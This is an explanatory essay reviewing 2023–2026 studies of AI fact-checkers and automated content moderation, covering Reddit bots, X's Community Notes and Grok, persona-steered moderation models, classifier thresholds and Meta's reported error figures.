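Most people have only a vague idea of how well an AI fact-checker works. For *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) asked 302 Americans on 1 November 2023, and their guesses averaged 70% and ranged from 0 to 100%. This uncertainty could make it easy for people to dismiss corrections they don't like.

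The researchers made up a claim that suits supporters of gun control: a drop in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest rate in 50 years. An AI fact-checker then reported that gun ownership had not changed. Liberal participants who favored gun control still endorsed the claim more than conservative participants who opposed gun control. Trust in AI did not predict who kept believing the claim.

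In a second study, run between June and August 2023 with about 1,070 people, the researchers told half of the participants that the system was 67% accurate and half that it was 97% accurate. They combined each person's politics and views on guns into one seven-point score. Each step toward the liberal end raised endorsement of the false claim, measured on a scale from −3 to 3, by 0.43 points with the 67% system and 0.28 points with the 97% system. Prior beliefs therefore still mattered, though less, when people were told the system was nearly always right. Liberals also rated the system as less reliable than conservatives did. This reverses the usual pattern in attitudes to fact-checking and makes sense only because the correction went against liberals' views.

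Amaddio and colleagues read this as a sign that people use a system's fallibility as an excuse. There is a more charitable reading, which they raise for the reliability ratings. A sensible person should give less weight to a less accurate checker. Suppose that a checker is equally accurate on true and false claims, and that it calls a claim false. The chance that the claim is nevertheless true is

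(prior belief × error rate) ÷ (prior belief × error rate + prior doubt × accuracy)

For a supporter of gun control who was 80% sure of the claim, a verdict from the 67% system lowers that confidence to (0.80 × 0.33) ÷ (0.80 × 0.33 + 0.20 × 0.67) = 0.66. The table compares that person with an opponent who was 30% sure.

| Belief before the fact-check | After "false" from a 67% system | After "false" from a 97% system |
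|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 11% |
| 30% | 17% | 1% |

The two unbiased readers start 50 points apart and end 49 points apart with the weaker system, but only 10 points apart with the stronger one. So a weaker influence of prior beliefs under the 97% label is not by itself evidence of motivated reasoning. The small size of the label's effect is better evidence, because the influence of prior beliefs fell by only about a third, whereas the gap between the two ideal readers shrinks by four-fifths. Some participants may not have believed the 97% figure. Participants rated that system's reliability at 4.99 out of 7, against 4.53 for the 67% system.

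The experiment had no human fact-checker, so it can't show whether people would respond differently to a human with a known error rate. The 97% figure was also invented, which Amaddio and colleagues call a mild deception. A platform that advertised such a number would need a system that achieved it, and a system's accuracy on spam or celebrity hoaxes is weak evidence of its accuracy on gun statistics.

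### When the checker argues its case

Unlike one-line labels, chatbots can answer objections, and with them the advantage of AI has reversed. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, 2026) recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine. Each described a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 that they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then debated it over three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. The experiment took place in 2025 or later.

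Some participants knew they were talking to an AI. Others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. The researchers maintained this deception with backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes. The model received the same instructions in both cases. A control group chatted with the AI about an unrelated subject.

Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points when people knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a person. Ballot and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction, expecting people to feel less threatened by an AI and to see it as more neutral. Instead, participants found the AI more threatening to their freedom to decide and less neutral than the supposed human. In a statistical analysis, the difference in perceived neutrality accounted for roughly two-thirds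 of the difference in persuasion. But participants rated neutrality after the debate, so the analysis can't show whether seeing their opponent as neutral helped change their minds or the reverse. People who have just changed their minds may be inclined to think well of whoever persuaded them.

The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that the "human" was really human. The people left in the human-label group may therefore be more gullible than those in the AI-label group, which would make the human label look more convincing than it is. The researchers found no difference between the groups in age, education or initial belief, but they couldn't check gullibility. They had also asked the model to write in a human-sounding, less polite way under both labels, and people may dislike bluntness more when it comes from an AI.

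An earlier experiment by Boissin and colleagues used a similar method on conspiracy theories in general and found that the label made no difference. Ballot and colleagues suspect their result differed because people want a human for questions about their own health and because public opinion of chatbots has worsened. Their sample may matter as much as either reason, since people who reject the COVID-19 vaccine often already believe that large institutions are lying to them, and may well count chatbot companies among those institutions.

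That suggests people may not always see AI as apolitical. The experiments by Chung, Moon and their colleagues called the source "AI" without naming an owner, but real chatbots have owners and sometimes known political leanings. *@Grok Is This True?* describes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which responses to fact-checks from Grok, the chatbot on X, split along party lines once people knew which model had written them. Responses to fact-checks from its rival Perplexity did not.

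An openly slanted chatbot can still persuade people. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one limited to left-leaning news sources and one to right-leaning ones, and instructed each to argue from its side. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, questioned a chatbot about each headline, and rated it again. When the chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust rose by about one point on a five-point scale. When it correctly called a headline false, trust fell by about 0.8 points.

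It made little difference whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics, except for true headlines that favored the other side. For those, trust rose less if the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant. He et al. think people's belief in machine objectivity may explain why a partisan bot works so well. But there was no human checker for comparison, so the explanations and sources that came with each verdict could explain it equally well. When participants in the second study could choose a bot, most chose one that shared their politics (89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives).

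The chatbots were also persuasive when they were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by about a point when the chatbot called it false, as much as it rose when the chatbot called it true. Trust in a false headline rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points when the chatbot called it true. Both bots had instructions to consult professional fact-checking sites such as Snopes wherever possible, but the right-leaning one still failed to confirm 14% to 20% of the true headlines.

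## What do people do when a machine moderates or checks them?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from ratings in surveys and experiments, mostly of decisions about other people's posts. Platform records can show what real users do after a removal or a fact-check, including users whose own posts were removed. But in these records, users were not randomly assigned to a human or a machine, which makes it harder to tell whether that difference caused their behavior.

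### After a removal on Reddit

When Reddit moderators remove a post, they often leave a public comment that names the user, gives the reason, and shows the moderator's account name. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, used these comments to follow 9.3 million users through 11.8 million moderation events between January 2021 and December 2025. They counted an account as a bot if its name contained "bot" or "auto", and as a shared team account if it contained "modteam". They presumed that humans ran the rest, which they call personal accounts.

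The researchers then scored how each user reacted. Self-censorship means a steep drop in posting. They compared the number of posts in a fixed period before and after the removal, adding 1 to the earlier count for the removed post itself:

change = log(posts after ÷ (posts before + 1))

P(self-censorship) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.443 × (change + 1.846)))

The second formula turns the change into a probability, which reaches 50% when posting has fallen by about 84%. Someone who made nine posts before the removal has a baseline of ten, and scores 7% after making ten posts in the next period, 16% after five, and 66% after one.

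Resistance means breaking the rules again. It depends on the share of a user's later activity that moderators also act against:

r = later removals ÷ (later posts + later removals)

P(resistance) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20 × (r − 0.5)))

The probability is 50% when r is one half and less than 1% when r is a quarter. (Zhou and colleagues print a slope of 0.2 in this formula, but only the 20 in their text reproduces the median they report.) Compliance is whatever remains:

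P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

A "compliant" user is therefore someone who kept posting and didn't often get caught again. That person may have accepted the rule or learned which words set off the filter.

Users corrected by a bot complied most and withdrew least. Their average probability of self-censorship was 0.072 lower than that of users corrected from a personal account and 0.085 lower than that of users corrected from a team account. Resistance barely differed, with a median of practically zero in all three groups. The source of the correction affected self-censorship about as much as the type of offence did. Average self-censorship was 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content and 0.081 after removals for bad formatting, a gap of 0.064.

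Zhou and colleagues call this an "impersonality advantage". People may see a bot's message as routine rule enforcement but take one from a named moderator as a personal judgment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that team accounts do worst because users can't tell whether they are dealing with a person, so an appeal seems pointless. The data don't cover what users thought, so both explanations are guesses.

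### What else differs between bots and people

Bots and humans on Reddit do different jobs. These are the reasons behind each group's explanations, calculated from Zhou and colleagues' counts. The remaining explanations fell outside these categories.

| Reason for removal | Bots | Team accounts | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account too new, unverified or low on karma (Reddit's points) | 55% | 18% | 15% |
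| Wrong format | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| Breach of a community's rules or scope | 8% | 29% | 26% |
| Low quality or no source | 5% | 17% | 16% |
| Spam or scams | 3% | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful or illegal content | 0.5% | 7% | 4% |

More than half of the bots' messages went to people whose only violation was being too new, and a newcomer can comply with that rule just by waiting. Newcomers also have few earlier posts, and someone with none has a baseline of one, so a single later post counts as no drop.

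The different mix of offences can't fully explain the bots' advantage, because it appeared in every category. But the categories are broad. "Harmful or illegal content" covers both copyright infringement and sexual messages. Within a category, bots catch what their operators thought to list, while people deal with cases that need interpretation. The gap was widest for harmful or illegal content, where the cases that bots and humans handle probably differ most. Bots and humans also work in different communities. Bots left explanations in 51,738 communities, personal accounts in 7,964 and team accounts in 1,559.

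Sorting accounts by name adds some error, since a volunteer called Talbot would count as a bot. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that an observational study can't establish cause. Most of the bots were probably simple programs such as Automoderator, which follow rules that volunteers write, so the results may not apply to a language model that interprets posts.

An older study of Reddit had a similar result on repeat offences. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert analysed a sample of 32 million posts from before modern chatbots. They found that explaining a removal lowered the odds that the user's later posts would also be removed, and that explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over explanations from bots. Zhou and colleagues likewise found next to no difference in resistance.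 They also found a difference in who stays, but that result is the most likely to be affected by differences between newcomers and regulars.

Zhou and colleagues also found that longer explanations went along with more resistance, especially after removals for harmful content. This is compatible with the 2019 result, because they compared explanations with one another rather than with no explanation. Moderators may also write longer explanations to people they already expect to cause trouble.

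### How Community Notes chooses a note

On X, people judge the machine's work. Raters mark each proposed Community Note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. To find the notes that win over people who usually disagree, an algorithm fits a model to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings. It gives each rater a number that lines up closely with their politics, negative for raters on the left and positive for those on the right.

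Suppose the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right. If the left gives a note 1 and the right gives it 0, a slant of −0.5 explains both ratings, and the note's helpfulness is 0. If both sides give a note 1, slant can't explain the ratings, so helpfulness has to be 0.5. X shows notes whose helpfulness is above a threshold. The model also pulls every helpfulness score toward zero until there are enough ratings to outweigh this pull, so a good note with few ratings stays hidden.

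X let the first AI writer into Community Notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X's owner, SpaceXAI, describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it must first pass automated checks on 50 practice notes, for example that its links work and that it avoids abuse and opinion. Its daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human raters still decide which notes X shows.

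By June 2026, one AI writer, built by X's team, was producing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

### How raters judged AI notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an independent AI note writer and ran it on X from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. It searched the web and X, decided whether a post needed a note, and wrote one if so. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these notes with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

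Raters in all three political groups gave AI notes better ratings on average:

| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: unhelpful | Human notes: unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

The advantage on the right is less secure than the table suggests. Li and Bakker also fitted a model that allows for some raters being stricter than others and some notes being better than others. With ratings scored from 0 to 1 and x standing for a rater's viewpoint, the model gives

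AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087x − 0.190x²

The model predicts an advantage for AI notes of 0.10 among both centrists and raters at −0.5 on the left, but only 0.01 among raters at +0.5 on the right. Beyond about +0.55, it predicts that raters prefer the human notes. So raters in the center and on the moderate left preferred AI notes, those on the moderate right rated the two roughly equally, and those on the far right probably preferred human notes. Differences in sources may partly explain this. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, against 1.6% for people, who were far more likely to cite posts on X.

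At first glance, the final outcomes contradict the ratings, because X showed a smaller share of the AI notes. The main reason is timing. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, while people can write a note as soon as they see the post. Where a post had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, which matters in a system that holds back notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker tried several ways of making the comparison fairer:

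| Notes compared | AI: shown as helpful | Human: shown as helpful | AI: rated unhelpful | Human: rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.07% | 18.02% | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.94% | 27.04% | 0.59% | 4.55% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other | 21.58% | 22.79% | 2.11% | 6.05% |
| Only ratings from people who rated every note on the post | 2.40% | 1.89% | 0.90% | 1.39% |

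The percentages in the last row are low because few notes still had enough ratings to qualify after most of the ratings were discarded. In all three adjusted comparisons, AI and human notes were about equally likely to appear. The AI's more robust advantage is that raters rarely rejected its notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and raters preferred the AI note in 54.4% of the rest. This preference is real but slight, and it concerns only one carefully built AI writer.

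When raters gave reasons, they credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). But 36.6% of their criticisms of AI notes included the complaint that the post didn't need a note, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Often the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. X's raters, who were judging actual notes, came to much the same view as people in the earlier surveys, who expected machines to be impartial and bad at context.

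### Did raters know which notes came from AI?

Raters could have known which notes were written by AI. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as clearly labeled, and Miller and colleagues say the label appears in purple text on the rating form and on the note's own page. Nobody has reported how many raters noticed it. Every AI note carried the label and no human note did, so we can't separate raters' reactions to the label from their reactions to the writing. The label may have lowered approval of the AI notes, with better sourcing more than making up the difference, or it may have raised approval.

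Some contributors object to AI involvement. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it as people send in ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May and found that 4.8% of the suggestions were protests against using AI at all. Grok hardly ever acted on these protests.

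Collaboration improved the drafts, but X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes as helpful, compared with 14.1% of AI-written and 9.0% of human-written notes in the same period. Most people who rated one version did not return to rate the next, and the median collaborative note had five raters. Collaborative notes also tended to cover posts that had no other note. Low participation explains the result better than hostility to AI, since X showed a larger share of fully AI-written notes as helpful than of either other kind.

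AI notes led human notes in those platform-wide figures but trailed them in Li and Bakker's raw result. Li and Bakker looked only at user-flagged posts that their AI had chosen, where the competing human notes had a head start. De and colleagues counted every note, including human notes on obscure posts that hardly anyone rates.

### Asking Grok

Besides the raters who check the machine's work on X, many other users ask the machine to check posts. Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer within seconds, and "Is this true?" quickly became a standard reply. Perplexity, a rival service, has run a similar account.

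Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand released the original study of this habit, *@Grok Is This True?*, in February 2026. Its first version counted 1.67 million requests to the two chatbots, or 7.6% of all interactions with them. A later version counts 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025, according to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026).

In a summary of the first version, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok for fact-checks, while Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. Users from both parties more often asked about posts by Republicans. Both chatbots also rated Republicans' posts as false more often, including Grok, which Republicans were more likely to use.

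Renault, Mosleh and Rand also tested accuracy against professional fact-checkers. In the first version, Grok's replies on X agreed with the professionals on 54.5% of ratings for a sample of 100 posts, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the later version, with 188 posts, the Grok 3 model agreed with the professionals 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok 3 did almost as well on this measure as another fact-checker would have, though the professionals did not agree with one another very often. The two chatbots agreed with each other on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other false.

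The study's survey experiment found that the chatbots' fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other research. Reactions to Grok's answers split by party, and Rand adds that trust in Grok was also highly polarized. Usage and trust both follow party lines, which makes it harder to argue that people go to a chatbot because it is neutral.

### Use is not acceptance

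People have sent Grok more than a million requests, but much of this use is casual, so the total may overstate how much they trust it. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, in many languages and on any subject. They classified 17.8% of the requests as attempts to verify something, and found that 76.8% of users had called on Grok only once. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to verify posts from January and February 2026 and used a language model to classify them. It labeled about a quarter as rhetorical or containing no real question. Some people who tag Grok under an opponent's post may mainly want to embarrass the opponent in public.

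Convenience explains much of the rest. In Wack and Warren's final sample, 3.3% of posts displayed a Community Note. In Li and Bakker's data, the human-written notes that eventually appeared took a median of nearly six hours to qualify. Grok answers in seconds and covers almost anything. According to an Indicator article on *@Grok Is This True?*, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found in a separate working paper that people requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's launch than the earlier trend predicted. If Grok did cause the drop, users were choosing a faster answer, and they need not have thought that a chatbot had more right to settle disputes than a panel of fellow users.

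People show whether they see a decision as legitimate when it goes against them, and users who ask Grok can ignore its reply, ask Perplexity instead, or argue. To find out whether people accept Grok's authority, researchers would need to follow users who got an answer they didn't want and see whether they deleted the post or stopped repeating the claim, which none of these studies did.

Ratings on X are even weaker evidence that people accept AI moderation, because the raters have power over the AI's notes. Someone who marks an AI note as helpful approves of that note and can still reject the next one.

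Only the Reddit study observed people who couldn't overrule a decision that went against them, and it is hard to tell whether they accepted the decision or were resigned to it. A user who gets a bot's message, fixes the title and posts again may think the rule is fair, may think it is silly but not worth fighting, or may assume that nobody would read a complaint. All three count as compliance, but a user who thinks the rule is fair would probably accept a stricter one, while the other two might not.

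## Where do value choices enter an automated moderation decision?

When a Reddit bot deletes a post for a badly formatted title, it is easy to see that the bot is only applying a rule a volunteer wrote. When a language model removes a joke as hate speech, more human choices are involved, but they are harder to see. People decide what the rule forbids, whose rulings count as correct, which model to use, how to instruct it, what level of confidence is required to remove a post, and who can challenge the result. Each of these choices involves a value judgment because it favors some users over others.

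### What the rule forbids

A platform could ban a slur outright, ban it only as an attack, or let members of the targeted group use it about themselves. An outright ban is easy to enforce, but it would also remove posts by people joking about their own community. Letting group members use the word avoids that, but the platform then has to find out, or guess, who belongs to the group.

Meta's move to AI review leaves its written rules unchanged, so its staff still make the value choices behind them, and some of those choices are openly political. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that Meta would remove content linked to QAnon, a conspiracy movement on the American right, and to antifa, a loose movement on the left, when the content also shows signs of a threat. Whether the two movements are equally dangerous is a political question, even if naming one from each side looks balanced.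 A model that enforced this rule perfectly would still be enforcing Meta's answer to that question.

### Whose judgments count as correct

Few rules are clear enough for a model to apply without examples. At Meta, human reviewers in effect define the right answer. The company tests a new AI system against the decisions of its "most experienced reviewers", and according to heise online, its models have learned partly from reviewers' past rulings on appeals.

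When reviewers start reading a rule differently, the amount of rule-breaking appears to change. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's estimate of how common nudity and sexual activity were on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organizes their work, so users may not have been posting more nudity.

Different judges would make different decisions. The most direct evidence is Barnoy's comparison, in which users agreed more often with an AI system than with professional moderators. The comments came from AOL's comment sections, which use OpenWeb's software and moderators. Before March 2026, when Barnoy submitted the article, OpenWeb emailed registered users and asked them whether to keep or remove 16 comments. Barnoy analyzed the 8,588 judgments that 863 people made on the ten uncivil comments, two for each of five kinds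 of offence. Participants saw only the text of each comment, without the article or the discussion around it.

| Judge | Share of comments kept | Agreement with users' judgments | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 66% | – | – |
| AI system | 70% | 65% | 0.19 |
| Professional moderators | 50% | 54% | 0.09 |

The last column corrects for luck, because two judges who both keep most comments will often agree by accident. Users kept 66.12% of comments and the AI kept 69.98%, so the agreement expected by chance is

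0.6612 × 0.6998 + 0.3388 × 0.3002 = 0.564

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judges actually cover:

(0.647 − 0.564) ÷ (1 − 0.564) = 0.19

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Users therefore agreed only slightly with the AI and hardly at all with the professionals.

The AI and the professionals gave the same ruling on six of the ten comments, so users could side with one against the other only on the remaining four. On three of those, most users sided with the AI. On the fourth, a hate speech comment, they split almost evenly. Four comments are too few to show that people in general judge as AI does, but they do show that trained professionals and the people they moderate can disagree about what should be removed.

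When AOL users chose to keep a comment, 38% of the time they said it wasn't toxic, and 35% of the time they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. Another 8% of the time they cited free speech or opposition to censorship. Many disagreements were therefore about what to do with a nasty comment, which more training examples cannot settle. An AI trained on the professionals' rulings would remove comments that most AOL users would keep, and one trained on users' rulings would keep comments that the professionals would block. Each could score well when tested against rulings from the group that trained it.

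### Which model does the judging

Platforms with the same rule can still reach different decisions if they use different models. Fasching and Lelkes (2025, *Model-Dependent Moderation*) ran identical content through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective, and found substantial variation. According to PsyPost's summary, the systems were most consistent on speech about race, gender and sexual orientation, and much less so on speech about education, social class or special interests. One system scored a hateful sentence about Christians very high, while another scored it much lower. Scores for a sentence about "woke people" also ranged widely.

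Some of these differences are mistakes, but others amount to differences of policy. In one test described by the Annenberg School for Communication, the sentences used a slur for a group while calling its members "great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from Mistral still treated the slur as harmful, whereas other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. Both readings are defensible, so a platform that chooses between these systems is also choosing a rule about slurs, perhaps without realizing it.

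The systems did worse on reclaimed slurs, which are a harder test. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined three such slurs and found that the models' agreement with human judgment was close to chance, and often below it. Accuracy figures obscured this. If 80% of the uses in a sample are harmless, for example, a system that approves everything is 80% accurate, even though it can't tell a friendly use from an attack.

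The results also varied by slur, so the same system can treat one community's way of talking more harshly than another's. Models built specifically for moderation included both strong and weak systems, as did other models. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they relied on words that name a group and missed implied hatred.

Newer models probably understand context better than the ones these audits tested. That should reduce mistakes, but it won't settle whether a slur in a compliment is acceptable. Replacing a model can also change decisions even when the rules stay the same. Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation, and unless these two models agree far more often than the audited ones did, one will remove some posts that the other would allow.

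### How the model is instructed

Two of the systems in the audit of reclaimed slurs, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, can't be steered with instructions, and their criteria were also the hardest to see. A platform that uses either one accepts the developer's idea of harm. General-purpose language models take instructions, so a platform can give them its own policy, but wording that policy also involves value choices.

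Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) at the University of Queensland tested how much instructions can change a model's judgments. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, they told six open models to adopt invented characters, or personas, from a database of 200,000. Each model took the Political Compass Test in each persona. The test places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. The researchers kept the 400 most extreme personas for each model and had the models judge hateful content in character. The three text models judged 10,000 statements, and the three models that can also read images judged 458 memes.

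In five of the six models, average accuracy across personas was within about 1.3 percentage points of the same model's accuracy without a persona. The sixth, a small image model, lost 6.5 points. But the personas differed in how much they flagged. In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, right-wing authoritarian personas flagged 31.5% of the statements as hate speech and left-wing libertarian ones flagged 36.7%. By my calculation from the published rates, the left-libertarian personas caught roughly 210 more hateful statements per 10,000 statements and wrongly flagged roughly 310 more harmless ones. A platform that looked only at accuracy would miss this difference, because the left-libertarian personas scored 77.9% and the right-wing authoritarian ones 78.9%.

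A persona's politics mattered more when the statements were about politics. Civelli and colleagues also used 688 Reddit statements that attacked political groups, all labeled hateful in the original dataset. The table shows how many of them Llama 3.1 70B flagged when given personas from the far economic left or right.

| Target of the statement | Flagged by left-wing personas | Flagged by right-wing personas |
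|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

With a partisan persona, the model more readily flagged hatred of its own side. A second large model, Qwen2.5 32B, did the same, while the small version of Llama flagged more content of every kind when given a left-wing persona. Civelli and colleagues suspect that the partisan pattern grows stronger with model size, but acknowledge that design differences between the models make this hard to establish.

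The experiment shows how instructions can affect a moderation model, but it doesn't measure the effect of platforms' actual instructions, since no sensible platform would tell its model to think like a far-left activist. An earlier study by the same team, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found that personas had minimal impact, though it covered only one model and one image task. If a system's instructions tilted it toward one party, a check of overall accuracy could easily miss the problem, so the platform would have to compare error rates for attacks on each side.

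### Where the threshold lies

Suppose a classifier scores a million posts, of which 10,000 (1%) break a rule. At a strict setting it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000 posts. At a lenient setting it catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.2%.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmless posts removed | 19,800 | 1,980 |
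| Share of removals that are correct | 31% | 75% |
| Share of all posts handled correctly | 97.9% | 99.4% |

At the strict setting, the classifier flags only 2% of harmless posts, but most removals are still wrong because harmless posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1.

Overall accuracy, shown in the last row, gives every error the same weight. Missing a death threat counts the same as deleting a birthday greeting, though hardly anyone believes those errors are equally bad. The lenient setting seems better than the strict one by this measure, but so would a system that removed nothing, because it would handle 99% of posts correctly.

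To compare the settings properly, a platform has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Going from lenient to strict catches 3,000 more violations and removes 17,820 more harmless posts:

17,820 ÷ 3,000 = 5.94

The strict setting is better if leaving up one violation is more than about six times as bad as removing one harmless post. Otherwise the lenient one is better. Most people would accept far more than six wrongful removals to catch one more image of child abuse, but many would not accept even one to catch one more mild insult.

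A platform can inform this judgment by measuring how many people see a threat before it comes down, or how many users stop posting after a wrongful removal. But these measurements can't determine how many wrongly removed jokes are as bad as one missed insult, because wrongful removals hurt speakers and missed violations hurt the people whom the posts attack. A poll could find the trade-off that most users prefer, but a majority that rarely suffers abuse may give too little weight to the harm it does to the minority that does, so letting the majority decide is also a value choice.

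Better technology eases the trade-off. A classifier that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of harmless posts would catch as much as the strict setting while deleting as few harmless posts as the lenient one. Somebody would still have to set its threshold, and so decide whether to use the improvement to catch more abuse or to delete fewer harmless posts. Language models that give a verdict instead of a score have thresholds too, for example in an instruction to act only when highly confident.

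Meta publicly changed its thresholds in January 2025, when it announced that it would allow more speech and focused its automated searches on severe harms such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. By mid-year it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Social Media Today objected that a company that enforces less will inevitably make fewer mistakes and let more harm through, and pointed to a steep fall in Meta's action against bullying and harassment. In the example above, switching from strict to lenient cuts wrongful removals by 90% without improving the classifier.

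Meta reported that violations were about as common as before in most categories, which suggests that reducing enforcement allowed little extra harm. Bullying and harassment became more common on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta attributed the increase largely to changes in how its reviewers label samples. Those changes make it hard for an outsider to tell how much extra harm resulted from the lower enforcement.

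### Which errors can be appealed

Appeals correct wrongful removals more readily than missed violations. In its account of the new AI systems, Meta promises an appeal to people whose content or accounts it acts against. People can report a post they think breaks the rules, but Meta does not promise them a second review if the AI leaves it up. If a platform with the lenient setting followed the same policy, 1,980 users could appeal a wrongful removal, while the targets of 4,000 missed violations would have no equivalent remedy.

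Appeals also depend on users knowing what happened. Meta employees told the Financial Times that the AI had hidden harmless posts as well as blocking them. Someone whose post is hidden may never find out.

Meta's models have learned partly from rulings on appeals, so which removals people appeal can then influence later decisions. A removal that nobody appeals produces no ruling. If speakers of some languages seldom appeal, perhaps because the form is confusing or they expect no answer, the models will learn from fewer corrections of mistakes in those languages.

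### What Meta counts as a mistake

In November 2026, Meta defended its new systems against its employees' complaints by citing its latest tests. In a statement quoted by Dupré, the company said the systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. If both figures hold, the AI does better on both sides of the trade-off between mistaken enforcement and missed violations, which moving a threshold alone cannot achieve.

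How much better the AI is depends on what the 13% refers to. Suppose that human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 910 of them correctly, which roughly matches Meta's overall record. An AI that finds 10% more violations correctly removes 1,001 posts. If it makes 13% fewer wrongful removals, it makes 78 instead of 90. But if the error rate falls by 13%, from 9% of removals to 7.8%, the AI makes about 85, because it also removes more posts. "Mistakes" could also include missed violations. The statement doesn't include sample sizes, languages or a breakdown by type of violation.

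The bigger question is what counts as a mistake. Meta publishes estimates of precision, the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of removed posts as violating or not under Meta's own policies. Two people may review the same post, with a third to break ties. Similarly, Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines a removal as wrongful if the content complied with the Community Standards.

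If Meta scored its AI tests the same way, a mistake is a decision that departs from Meta's rules as its reviewers read them. This is a reasonable way to check whether a system applies the rules, but it can't show whether the rules are good. Under a flat ban on a slur, removing a post by a user who has reclaimed the word counts as correct. If Meta relaxed the ban the next day, the same removal would count as a mistake. Testing a model against experienced reviewers after training it on reviewers' rulings also favors the model, which may have learned their blind spots along with their skill.

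The public figures so far show no dramatic change in precision. It was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). But precision does not count missed violations, so a company can raise it by becoming more lenient, as in the threshold example.

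An overall figure also says little about hard cases. Each quarter Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam and fewer than 10 million pieces of content that incite or threaten violence. If 92% of 300 million spam removals were correct and only half of 10 million removals for violence were, overall precision would still be 91%:

(0.92 × 300 + 0.50 × 10) ÷ 310 = 0.91

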